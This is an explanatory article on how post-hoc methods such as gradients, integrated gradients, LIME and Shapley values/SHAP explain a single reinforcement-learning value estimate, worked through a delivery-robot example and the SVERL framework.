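# Explaining a single value estimate from a learned model, and how far the explanation justifies a decision

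## What is a value estimate, and what is a post-hoc explanation of one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Many agents also learn to predict how much reward will follow from their current situation. This prediction is a single number called a value estimate. When a neural network produces the estimate, the number alone does not show which features of the situation made it high or low. Post-hoc explanation methods try to identify those features after training, without changing the model.

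### Reward, return and value

The theory describes the agent's situation as a state, usually a list of features such as a vehicle's speed or a battery's charge. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that can be negative. The designer of a robot that collects empty cans might give it one point per can and subtract three points whenever its battery dies and somebody has to fetch it.

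The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, so the quantity of interest is the sum of the rewards still to come, the *return*. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write the return from time $t$ as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ to the return.

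A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses: for each state it gives the probability of each action. Future rewards depend on what the agent goes on to do, so an expected return has a definite size only under a stated policy. There are two versions, the state value $v$ and the action value $q$:

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s]$$

$$q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s, a]$$

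The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ denotes the average over all outcomes that chance and the policy could produce, given the conditions after the bar, which hold at time $t$. The state value is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$ throughout. The action value is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not $\pi$ would have chosen it, and follows $\pi$ from then on. Both are value functions, and an agent that has action values can act by choosing the action with the largest one.

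Because a value is an average, one outcome can neither confirm nor refute it. Suppose the reward of 10 arrives on the third step half the time and otherwise never. The expected return is then 4.05, which no single run can produce.

The agent does not know these averages and has to learn approximations, for which the usual symbol is a capital $Q$. In Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, the agent corrects its estimate after each step:

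$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the old estimate was 8, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new state is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate moves from 8 to 8.2. Because each update relies on another estimate that is still being learned, an error in one can spread to its neighbours. In small problems, the agent can keep a table with one entry for each state and action. In large ones, a neural network replaces the table, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes. The standard example is the Deep Q-Network (DQN).

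### Where such numbers are used

Game engines use value estimates to rank positions. The chess engine Stockfish assigns a value to each position it considers and uses those values to search for the best move. It originally calculated them from chess concepts that experts had written in by hand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the replacement, a neural network that takes basic inputs and was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. The network learned to imitate search results rather than average observed returns, but Stockfish still uses its output as a value estimate.

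Value estimates have more serious consequences when they are used to control physical systems. Beechey and colleagues cite work on nuclear fusion and ask whether operators should entrust a reactor to an agent whose decisions they cannot understand. Medical researchers have also trained action values on patient records to recommend treatments. The actions are the treatments, and the reward is based on the patient's survival.

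Language-model training relies on a related number that is easy to confuse with a value. A *reward model* is a model trained on human preferences that gives a language model's response a score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model gives each response $y$ to the prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the scores imply a probability that a judge would prefer the first response:

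$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the model so that the responses people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. A one-point lead corresponds to a predicted probability of about 73 percent that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response.

A reward model scores a response rather than forecasting a return. Lambert explains that in the standard set-up, one prompt and one response make up the whole episode, and the score covers the complete response, so no later rewards remain to predict. Some training methods add a value function, which predicts the expected return from each point partway through the response. According to a chapter summary from Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, methods without a value function, such as GRPO and RLOO, have made a technique that relies on one less central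 to modern language models. Reward models have also become somewhat less central, since training for reasoning often checks answers directly, but the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 still uses them in its last stage.

What there is to explain differs between an action value and a reward-model score. If an action value of 10 is correct, the expected total of discounted future reward is 10. A reward-model score is meaningful only relative to other scores, because the formula for predicted preferences uses only the differences between them. Adding 100 to every score would leave every predicted preference unchanged.

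### Why a nonlinear estimate hides its reasons

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete, and it will recur. A delivery robot observes two features of its situation: its battery charge $b$, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and the clearness of its path $p$, from 0 (blocked) to 1 (clear). It can deliver its parcel now or wait. Its learned action values are

$$Q(\text{deliver}) = 4b + 2p + 4bp$$

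$$Q(\text{wait}) = 1 + 6b + 2p$$

With a full battery and a clear path ($b = p = 1$), the estimates are 10 for delivering and 9 for waiting, so the robot delivers.

The formula for waiting is linear. It adds a constant to a fixed multiple of each feature, so anyone can read the reasons directly from it. Another tenth of battery charge adds 0.6 points, whatever the state of the path. In this case, the battery charge accounts for 6 of the 9 points, since the estimate would be 3 with an empty battery.

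The formula for delivering contains the product $4bp$, and the reading breaks down. Charging the battery from empty to full adds 4 points if the path is blocked and 8 if it is clear. Clearing the path adds 2 points if the battery is empty and 6 if it is full. So how much of the 10 is due to the battery? Taking each feature away in turn from the full case gives 8 for the battery and 6 for the path, which is 14 points in an estimate of 10. Adding each one alone to the empty case gives 4 and 2, which leaves 4 points unclaimed. Those four points belong to the combination, and any division of them between the two features needs a rule from outside the formula. (Shapley values, which come from game theory, are the best-known such rule.)

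Dependence of this kind is common in real control problems. In the classic problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a fast swing can mean that the pole is about to fall or that it is righting itself, depending on the angle. A linear function with separate terms for angle and speed cannot represent this. A designer can add a product term by hand, as in the robot's formula, but the number of possible terms grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features give 1,024 products if each feature is either included or left out. Much of the appeal of a neural network is that it can learn such dependences without anyone listing them, but this also means that there is no list for a person to consult afterwards.

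The robot's formulas are short enough to read, but they stand in for a network that nobody could read. They are useful because any explanation of the robot can be checked against them.

### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

One response is to avoid opaque models from the start. A model is *intrinsically* interpretable if its form lets a person follow it. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, gives decision trees and policies written as programs as examples. A post-hoc method starts with an opaque model and derives an explanation of it. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and counted 54 that learn an understandable policy directly. Another 34 leave the decisions to the opaque model and train a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that imitates it.

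The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that models don't generally have to be opaque to be accurate. She says simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data are a table of meaningful features. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predicts equally well. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results revealed errors in the data and led to much larger gains.

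Her argument is strong for tables of that sort but harder to apply to value functions such as those used in chess. Stockfish's older evaluation was built from concepts that a player would recognise, and its developers had tested and tuned it at length. In a 60,000-game test reported by Stockfish, the version with the neural network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 points on the Elo rating scale. Stockfish removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether in version 16.1. Another kind of readable model might still match the network, but the result shows how much performance a developer may have to give up for readability. Rudin's advice concerns high-stakes decisions, where that loss may be worth accepting. Post-hoc methods are for the remaining cases, where somebody already relies on an opaque model or has found no readable one that is good enough.

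Rudin also notes that "explanation" refers to how the model works, not how the world works, which holds for every method of this kind. An accurate explanation of the robot's estimate would show how the inputs $b = 1$ and $p = 1$ yield 10, but not that the corridor is clear.

### One case or the whole policy

An explanation can also be *local*, concerning one output such as the estimate of 10 at $b = p = 1$, or *global*, describing the model across all its inputs. For the robot, part of a global explanation would be that it never delivers when its battery is at half charge or below, or when $p$ is 0.75 or less. That helps when deciding where to deploy the robot, but it doesn't explain why this particular estimate was 10.

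Some researchers think local explanations leave out too much. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a value function predicts future reward without showing the actions that are supposed to earn it, so an operator has to take the agent's evaluation on trust. They propose a kind of flow chart of the policy. Their method groups states the agent has visited by the action it would choose in each. It then repeatedly splits the groups on the yes-or-no feature that makes the most difference to the value estimates within a group, until no feature makes much difference. Finally, it calculates how often the agent moves from one group to another. The chart shows a supervisor what the agent is likely to do next, though with some approximation, because the states in a group are only roughly alike.

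Their complaint is fair and applies to the robot. The estimate of 10 sums up future driving, unloading and recharging, which an explanation that mentions only $b$ and $p$ leaves out. Still, a person who must act on one estimate needs an explanation of that estimate, and a summary of the policy may fit the case badly. For language models, local explanations are the more common kind, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), because individual predictions are easier to inspect.

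Even for a single case, it is easy to run different requests together. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, meaning the actions it takes, from the outcomes of those actions and from its predictions of those outcomes, and they complain that earlier work often left unclear which of these it was explaining. The robot in the corridor, with its full battery and clear path, raises three questions:

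- Why is the estimate for delivering 10? This asks about a prediction, and an answer has to say what the battery and the path each had to do with it.
- Why does the robot deliver and not wait? This asks about behaviour, and it involves the 9 as much as the 10.
- Is delivering right? No part of the scheme covers this one. It asks for a justification, the considerations that make an action right or acceptable whatever process produced it, and for the robot those might include who is standing in the corridor and whether anybody wants the parcel now.

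## How is one estimate divided among the inputs?

Attribution methods try to explain why the robot's estimate for delivering is 10. They assign each input a number, called an attribution, meant to show its share in one output. Here, the battery charge gets one number and the path gets another. The methods differ in how they treat the four points that come from the product $4bp$.

The methods also differ in what they compare the estimate with. The meaning of a share in 10 points depends on whether the comparison is with a flat battery in a blocked corridor or with an average working day. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind depends on such choices and that researchers should report them along with the numbers.

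### Slopes and removals

The cheapest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. For the robot,

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial b} = 4 + 4p = 8, \qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial p} = 2 + 4b = 6$$

at $b = p = 1$. Losing a hundredth of the battery's charge would therefore cost 0.08 points. Software for training neural networks already computes slopes like these, so the explanation costs almost nothing extra.

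The 8 is correct as a rate of change but not as a share of the estimate, because 8 and 6 add up to 14 rather than to the estimate. A gradient can also be 0 for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network that computes $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though the output is higher there than at $x = 0$. Similarly, if extra battery charge stops affecting a value network's estimate above 80 percent, the gradient at full charge gives the battery no credit.

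Occlusion gets past flat stretches by taking one large step. It replaces a single input with its value in a reference $x'$ and records the drop:

$$A_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i)$$

With $(0,0)$ as the reference, the robot's attributions are again 8 and 6. They match the gradient only because the robot's formula is a straight line in each input when the other stays fixed.

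Occlusion counts the four shared points twice, since removing either input eliminates them. It can also undercount. Suppose a robot has two full batteries and needs only one. Removing either battery changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of 0, although removing both would strand the robot.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that uses slopes but does not depend on the slope at a single point. *Integrated gradients* measures the slope at every point on the straight line from the reference to the input, takes the average, and multiplies it by the distance that the input has moved:

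$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the battery and the path both equal $\alpha$. The estimate's slope with respect to the battery is $4 + 4\alpha$, which rises from 4 to 8 and averages 6. Its slope with respect to the path is $2 + 4\alpha$, which averages 4. The result, $(6, 4)$, adds up to 10, the difference between the estimates at the two ends. This always happens, because adding up a function's slopes along a line recovers its total change. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

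In practice, a computer adds up slopes at a limited number of points. With 20 evenly spaced points, ending at the input, the robot's attributions are 6.1 and 4.1, which together are 2 percent too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5 percent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the known difference and to use more points if the sum is off.

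"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also advises choosing a reference that carries no signal and has an output near 0, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. A value function rarely has such a neutral input. For this robot, a charge of 0 means that the battery is flat. Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ therefore explains why the robot's value estimate is higher than a stranded robot's, which may not be what its operator wants to know.

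### LIME

A different approach is to replace the model, near the case in question, with a formula simple enough to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME switches random subsets of the inputs off, runs the model on each altered case, and fits a simple formula $g$ to the outputs. Cases closer to the original count for more. The method chooses the explanation that minimises

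$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared error of $g$ in approximating the model $f$. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity, which in the paper means limiting the number of inputs that $g$ may use. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the altered case $z$ and the original $x$ grows, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly.

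With each input either on or off, the robot has only four cases, and their estimates are 0, 4, 2 and 10. If all four count equally, the best linear formula is $-1 + 6b + 4p$. Its weights agree with integrated gradients. No linear formula fits all four cases, and this one is off by one point in each. For a full battery and a clear path, for example, it predicts 9, while the model's estimate is 10.

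If the cases with one input off count a quarter as much as the original, and the case with both off counts a sixteenth as much, the best formula becomes $-2.56 + 7.2b + 5.2p$, which predicts 9.84 for the original. Narrower weighting brings the attributions closer to $(8, 6)$, the values given by the gradient. The width $\sigma$ therefore determines how much the explanation reflects small changes rather than the broader pattern, and the model does not determine which width to use.

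LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 decision trees in less than 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, though explaining a prediction from an image network took about 10 minutes. LIME can also reveal that a model bases its predictions on irrelevant features. One of their models sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

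Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be so nonlinear near a case that no linear formula describes it faithfully there. Random sampling is another weakness, though they consider LIME fairly robust to it because samples far from the case get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) nevertheless identifies sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation that users should not overlook.

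### Shapley values and SHAP

Integrated gradients raises both inputs together. If they are raised one at a time instead, each input's contribution depends on the order. If the battery goes first, it adds 4 points and the path then adds 6. If the path goes first, it adds 2 and the battery then adds 8. The Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all possible orders. For the robot, this again gives $(6, 4)$.

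The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide what a group of players earns together. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties make a majority and none can make one alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even though the third party has far fewer seats.

When the players are inputs, the calculation needs a *coalition payoff* $u(C)$, the output assigned to the model when only the inputs in the set $C$ are known. (Papers usually write it as $v$ and call it a value function, which invites confusion with expected return.) For a set $N$ of $d$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

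$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(d - |C| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[u(C \cup \{i\}) - u(C)\big]$$

The bracketed term is what $i$ adds to the coalition $C$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$ in a random order. With $(0,0)$ as the reference, the robot's payoffs are 0 for no inputs, 4 for the battery alone, 2 for the path alone and 10 for both. The battery's value is $\tfrac12(4 - 0) + \tfrac12(10 - 2) = 6$.

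Many other rules would divide the 10 points. The argument for this one is that, once the payoffs are fixed, it is the only rule that satisfies all four of the following axioms.

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the payoff with all inputs known minus the payoff with none known.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Linearity: if one payoff is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
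- Nullity: an input that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.

The robot's formula shows why the axioms allow only one division. Its payoffs are the sum of three simpler games, in which the battery alone brings 4 points, the path alone brings 2, and the two together bring another 4. Nullity and efficiency require that all the points in a one-input game go to the input that brings them. In the joint game the inputs are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency require that each get 2. Linearity requires that each input's shares from the three games be added, so the division has to be $(6, 4)$. Sarpong and Commey give the general proof, which breaks any payoff into games of this type.

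Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. Dividing the 10 points equally, 5 to each input, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but it would also give an equal share to an input that the model ignores, such as the colour of the corridor's walls.

Shapley values reached a much wider public in machine learning through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same form, a constant plus one number for each input that is present:

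$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i, \qquad z_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

They then proved that only the Shapley values give an explanation of this form with three properties. The explanation matches the model's output for the case in question, attributes nothing to missing inputs, and is consistent. Consistency means that an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

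Their best-known algorithm, Kernel SHAP, works much like LIME. It fits a linear formula to cases with inputs switched on and off, but it takes each case's weight from the theory of Shapley values. The all-off and all-on cases have infinite weight, so the formula must be exact there. For the robot, it must give 0 at $(0,0)$ and 10 at $(1,1)$. The other two cases have equal weight, and the best fit is $6b + 4p$, without LIME's missing point.

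Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for some functions but not others. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with zero as the reference for both inputs. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the reference. The Shapley values are one half each, because the output stays at zero unless both inputs change from the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

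### What the estimate is compared with

The robot's Shapley values so far compare its state with a flat battery and a blocked path. If the robot always leaves its dock fully charged, $(1,0)$ is the natural comparison instead. The model and the estimate stay the same, but the battery now gets 0 because it is charged in both states, and the path gets the entire difference of 6.

The reference can also be a distribution of inputs. The payoff of a coalition is then the average estimate when the inputs in the coalition keep their actual values and the others vary over the distribution. Suppose the robot meets all four combinations of an empty or full battery and a blocked or clear path equally often, and its average estimate is 4. Knowing that the battery is full raises the average to 7, knowing that the path is clear raises it to 6, and knowing both gives 10. The Shapley values are now 3.5 for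 the battery and 2.5 for the path. They add up to 6, the difference between the estimate of 10 and the average of 4.

A further choice appears when the inputs are related. Suppose that only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ ever occur, equally often, perhaps because the same staff who charge the robot also clear its corridor. The average estimate is 5. What should the payoff be when only the full battery is known? There are two standard definitions:

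$$u_{\text{marginal}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_C, X_{\bar C})\big], \qquad u_{\text{conditional}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_C = x_C\big]$$

where $x_C$ stands for the known inputs and $X_{\bar C}$ for the missing ones. The marginal version draws the path from its overall distribution and ignores the battery. The path is clear half the time, so the payoff is 7. The conditional version draws it only from cases with a full battery, where the path is always clear, so the payoff is 10. The marginal attributions are $(3, 2)$ and the conditional ones are $(2.5, 2.5)$.

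| Calculation | Battery | Path | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8 | 6 | 14 | How fast does the estimate change with a small change in one input? |
| Occlusion, reference (0,0) | 8 | 6 | 14 | How far does it fall if one input drops to 0 and the other stays? |
| Integrated gradients from (0,0) | 6 | 4 | 10 | How much does each input add as both rise together? |
| Linear fit, corners weighted equally | 6 | 4 | 10, with a constant of −1 | Which linear formula comes closest across all four corners? |
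| Shapley, reference (0,0) | 6 | 4 | 10 | How much does each input add, on average, when they rise from 0 one at a time? |
| Shapley, four corners equally likely | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | Why is the estimate above its average of 4? |
| Shapley, two corners, marginal | 3 | 2 | 5 | Which inputs does the formula use to rise above its average of 5? |
| Shapley, two corners, conditional | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | How much does learning each input raise the expected estimate above 5? |

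### Marginal or conditional

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional payoff. To simplify the computation, they allowed users to assume that the inputs are independent, which makes the conditional payoff equal to the marginal one. A further shortcut puts average inputs into the model instead of averaging its outputs. In the two-corner case, this shortcut starts from $Q(0.5, 0.5) = 4$, although the robot's average estimate is 5, and assigns $(3.5, 2.5)$ to the two inputs.

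According to Beechey and colleagues, researchers once treated the marginal payoff as a fairly easy approximation to the conditional one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) and Janzing and colleagues, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), then argued that it may be the better choice, because an input the model never uses should get an attribution of 0 and only the marginal payoff guarantees this.

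Suppose a second robot's estimate is $10b$, which ignores the path. It agrees with the first robot's estimate at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the only cases that occur. The second robot's marginal attributions are $(5, 0)$, which is correct if the question is which inputs the formula uses. Its conditional attributions are $(2.5, 2.5)$, the same as the first robot's, because a clear path always means a full battery. Anyone using the conditional attributions to find out whether the path sensor affects the estimate would wrongly conclude that it does.

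Frye and colleagues (2020) object that the marginal payoff uses estimates for combinations of inputs that cannot occur, which for the first robot are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The robot's formula gives reasonable numbers there, but a neural network's output for cases unlike any in its training can be almost anything. If the estimate at $(1,0)$ were 14 instead of 4, the marginal attributions would move from $(3, 2)$ to $(5.5, -0.5)$. The clear path would appear to count against delivering, even though no estimate the robot ever uses would have changed. Defenders of the conditional payoff also have an answer about unused inputs. They intend the attribution to measure the information an input carries about the output, and a clear path does carry information about $10b$.

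Much of the dispute disappears once the question is specific. The marginal payoff is right for debugging a network or tracing the effect of a broken sensor, though it may depend on outputs nobody has tested. The conditional payoff is better for describing which observations go along with high estimates in normal operation. Neither payoff shows what would happen in the corridor if somebody charged the battery.

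Value functions add a complication because the agent's policy helps determine which states occur. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional payoff and average over the states the agent visits under its policy. Changing the policy can therefore change the explanation of an estimate even if the value function stays the same.

The labels are also easy to mix up, so it is safer to check the formula than the name. Many papers call the marginal payoff "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional one "observational" or "on-manifold". *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values for a learned value function and uses them to guide the agent's further training. Its equations follow the usual labels, but its abstract calls the marginal calculation on-manifold and the conditional one off-manifold.

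### What the axioms leave open

Kumar and colleagues (2020) made a broader objection, that satisfying the axioms does not ensure that attributions tell users what they want to know. From the attributions $(6, 4)$, the robot's operator might expect the estimate to fall by 3 points at half charge and by 6 with a flat battery. It would actually fall by 4 points, from 10 to 6, at half charge and by 8 with a flat battery. The Shapley calculation is correct, but the axioms govern how to divide a total and do not guarantee that an input's share predicts the effect of changing that input.

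The formula $6b + 4p$ would give the same attributions, and the operator's guess would be correct for it. The attributions alone therefore can't show which kind of model produced them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about this problem in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if the set of functions the model might be is less complex given both the explanation and the output than given the output alone. In this sense, SHAP is informative if the model is known to be a shallow decision tree, but not if it could be any decision tree.

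Sarpong and Commey discuss the related use of Shapley values to decide which inputs a model should keep. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen found counterexamples where the values satisfy the axioms but are still a poor guide to that choice. The reply is that the payoff has to match the purpose. Someone selecting inputs should define the payoff by how well the model performs with each subset, and someone explaining an estimate should define it by the estimate. Beechey and colleagues similarly define separate payoffs for an agent's choices, returns and predictions.

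This supports the Shapley formula well, but it gives weaker support to the usual claim that the axioms single out one answer. They do so only after someone has chosen the payoff and the reference, and for the robot those choices moved the battery's share from 6 to 2.5. The axioms also don't help with the half-charge question, which the operator can answer more directly by running the model at half charge.

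### Cost and approximation

Every coalition needs a payoff, and each added input doubles the number of coalitions. The robot's two inputs give 4 coalitions, while 20 inputs would give more than a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs. If the reference is a distribution, each payoff is also an average over many states, which multiplies the computation.

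TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact Shapley values for sets of trees, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the trees. Other models usually need sampling. One method draws random orders of the inputs and averages what each input adds. For the robot with reference $(0,0)$, the battery adds either 4 or 8 in each draw. After 100 draws, the average is typically within about 0.2 of the true value of 6, and halving the error takes four times as many draws. Kernel SHAP instead samples coalitions and fits its weighted formula to them.

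Sampling has to start over for every state, and again whenever the agent learns something new. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by training neural networks to produce the explanations. Their method, FastSVERL, uses two networks to explain a value estimate.

The payoff network sees a state $s$ with some features hidden and tries to predict the full estimate $\hat v(s)$. Its training minimises

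$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,C}\,\big|\hat v(s) - h(s_C)\big|^2$$

where $s_C$ holds the visible features and $h$ is the network's prediction. The error cannot reach zero, since different states look alike when features are hidden, and the best possible prediction is their average. In the robot's four-corner world, a network that sees only a full battery faces targets of 4 and 10 and should learn to predict 7. That is exactly the conditional payoff.

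The Shapley network takes the whole state and outputs an attribution $\phi_i(s)$ for every feature. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,C}\,\Big|u_s(C) - u_s(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i(s)\Big|^2$$

where $u_s(C)$ is the payoff for state $s$ and the coalitions appear in the proportions that Kernel SHAP uses. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features so that the attributions add up. After training, explaining a new state takes a single pass through the network.

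Beechey and Şimşek checked the networks' accuracy on a small version of Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden code from clues. It had 8 features and 53 states, few enough to calculate exact values. They explained the agent's expected return, which needs an additional network. Every network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. Networks trained on another network's approximate output were less accurate than those trained on exact values, so errors build up from one network to the next.

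Another test on the same game dealt directly with value estimates. The agent was still learning, so the explanation networks had to keep up with it. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the error jumped when the agent's play improved, but it stayed fairly low with 10 or 50.

Evidence from larger problems is weaker. In versions of Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states, the payoff networks converged after 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the Shapley networks after 0.7 to 0.8 million. These networks explained the agent's choice of action. The number of updates hardly rose as the game grew, even though 36 features form almost 69 billion coalitions. But nobody could calculate the exact answers for comparison, and Beechey and Şimşek point out that the training error does not measure accuracy. A Shapley network can have a low training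 error while reproducing the payoff network's mistakes.

Another version left out the payoff network and trained the Shapley network directly on the model's output for one randomly drawn state that matched the visible features. Single draws are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. On the small game, this version halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact payoffs. It still requires a way to draw matching states. This is hard when features vary continuously, as the robot's battery charge does, because the agent's records may contain hardly any states with the same reading.

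## Does explaining the estimate explain the agent's choice?

The attributions (6, 4) explain why the robot's estimate for delivering is 10, but not why the robot delivers. If waiting had been worth 11 instead of 9, the robot would have waited, even though the estimate for delivering and its attributions would have been the same.

Beechey and colleagues cite three papers from 2020 and 2021 that applied SHAP to an agent's value function. They warn that anyone who reads such attributions as reasons for the agent's behaviour may misunderstand that behaviour.

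### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

The SVERL framework (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) has a separate calculation for each of three targets. *Behaviour* is the probability that the agent takes a certain action, *outcome* is the return it can expect, and *prediction* is the value estimate. An earlier version, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), called these the policy, the performance and the value function.

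All three calculations use the Shapley formula, and only the coalition payoff changes. For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a set $C$ of known features, the payoffs are

$$u_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S, a) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

$$u_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big]$$

$$u_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat v(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

Here $S$ is a state that the agent visits under its policy. The prediction payoff is the conditional payoff for the value estimate, and the behaviour payoff averages the action's probability in the same way.

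The outcome payoff needs a new policy, $\mu_C$. In state $s$, the agent chooses actions using the averaged probabilities from the behaviour payoff, as if it could see only the features in $C$. In every other state, it sees all the features and follows its usual policy. Hiding a feature can therefore change the return only by changing what the agent does in $s$.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the three payoffs with a car that navigates by road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles. The car turns right and reaches a second junction, where the sign points left and shows 2 miles. It turns left and arrives at its destination. Each move subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 10, without discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have reached the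 destination by an equally long route. Turning right at the second would have taken the car off the map and ended the trip with a return of −1.

The car makes half its decisions at each junction. If it observes neither feature, it turns right with probability 0.5, and the average estimate is 8.5. Either feature alone identifies the junction.

| Junction and target | Neither known | Direction only | Distance only | Both known | Shapley value of each feature |
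|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| First: expected return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First: value estimate | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Second: expected return | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Second: value estimate | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | +0.25 |

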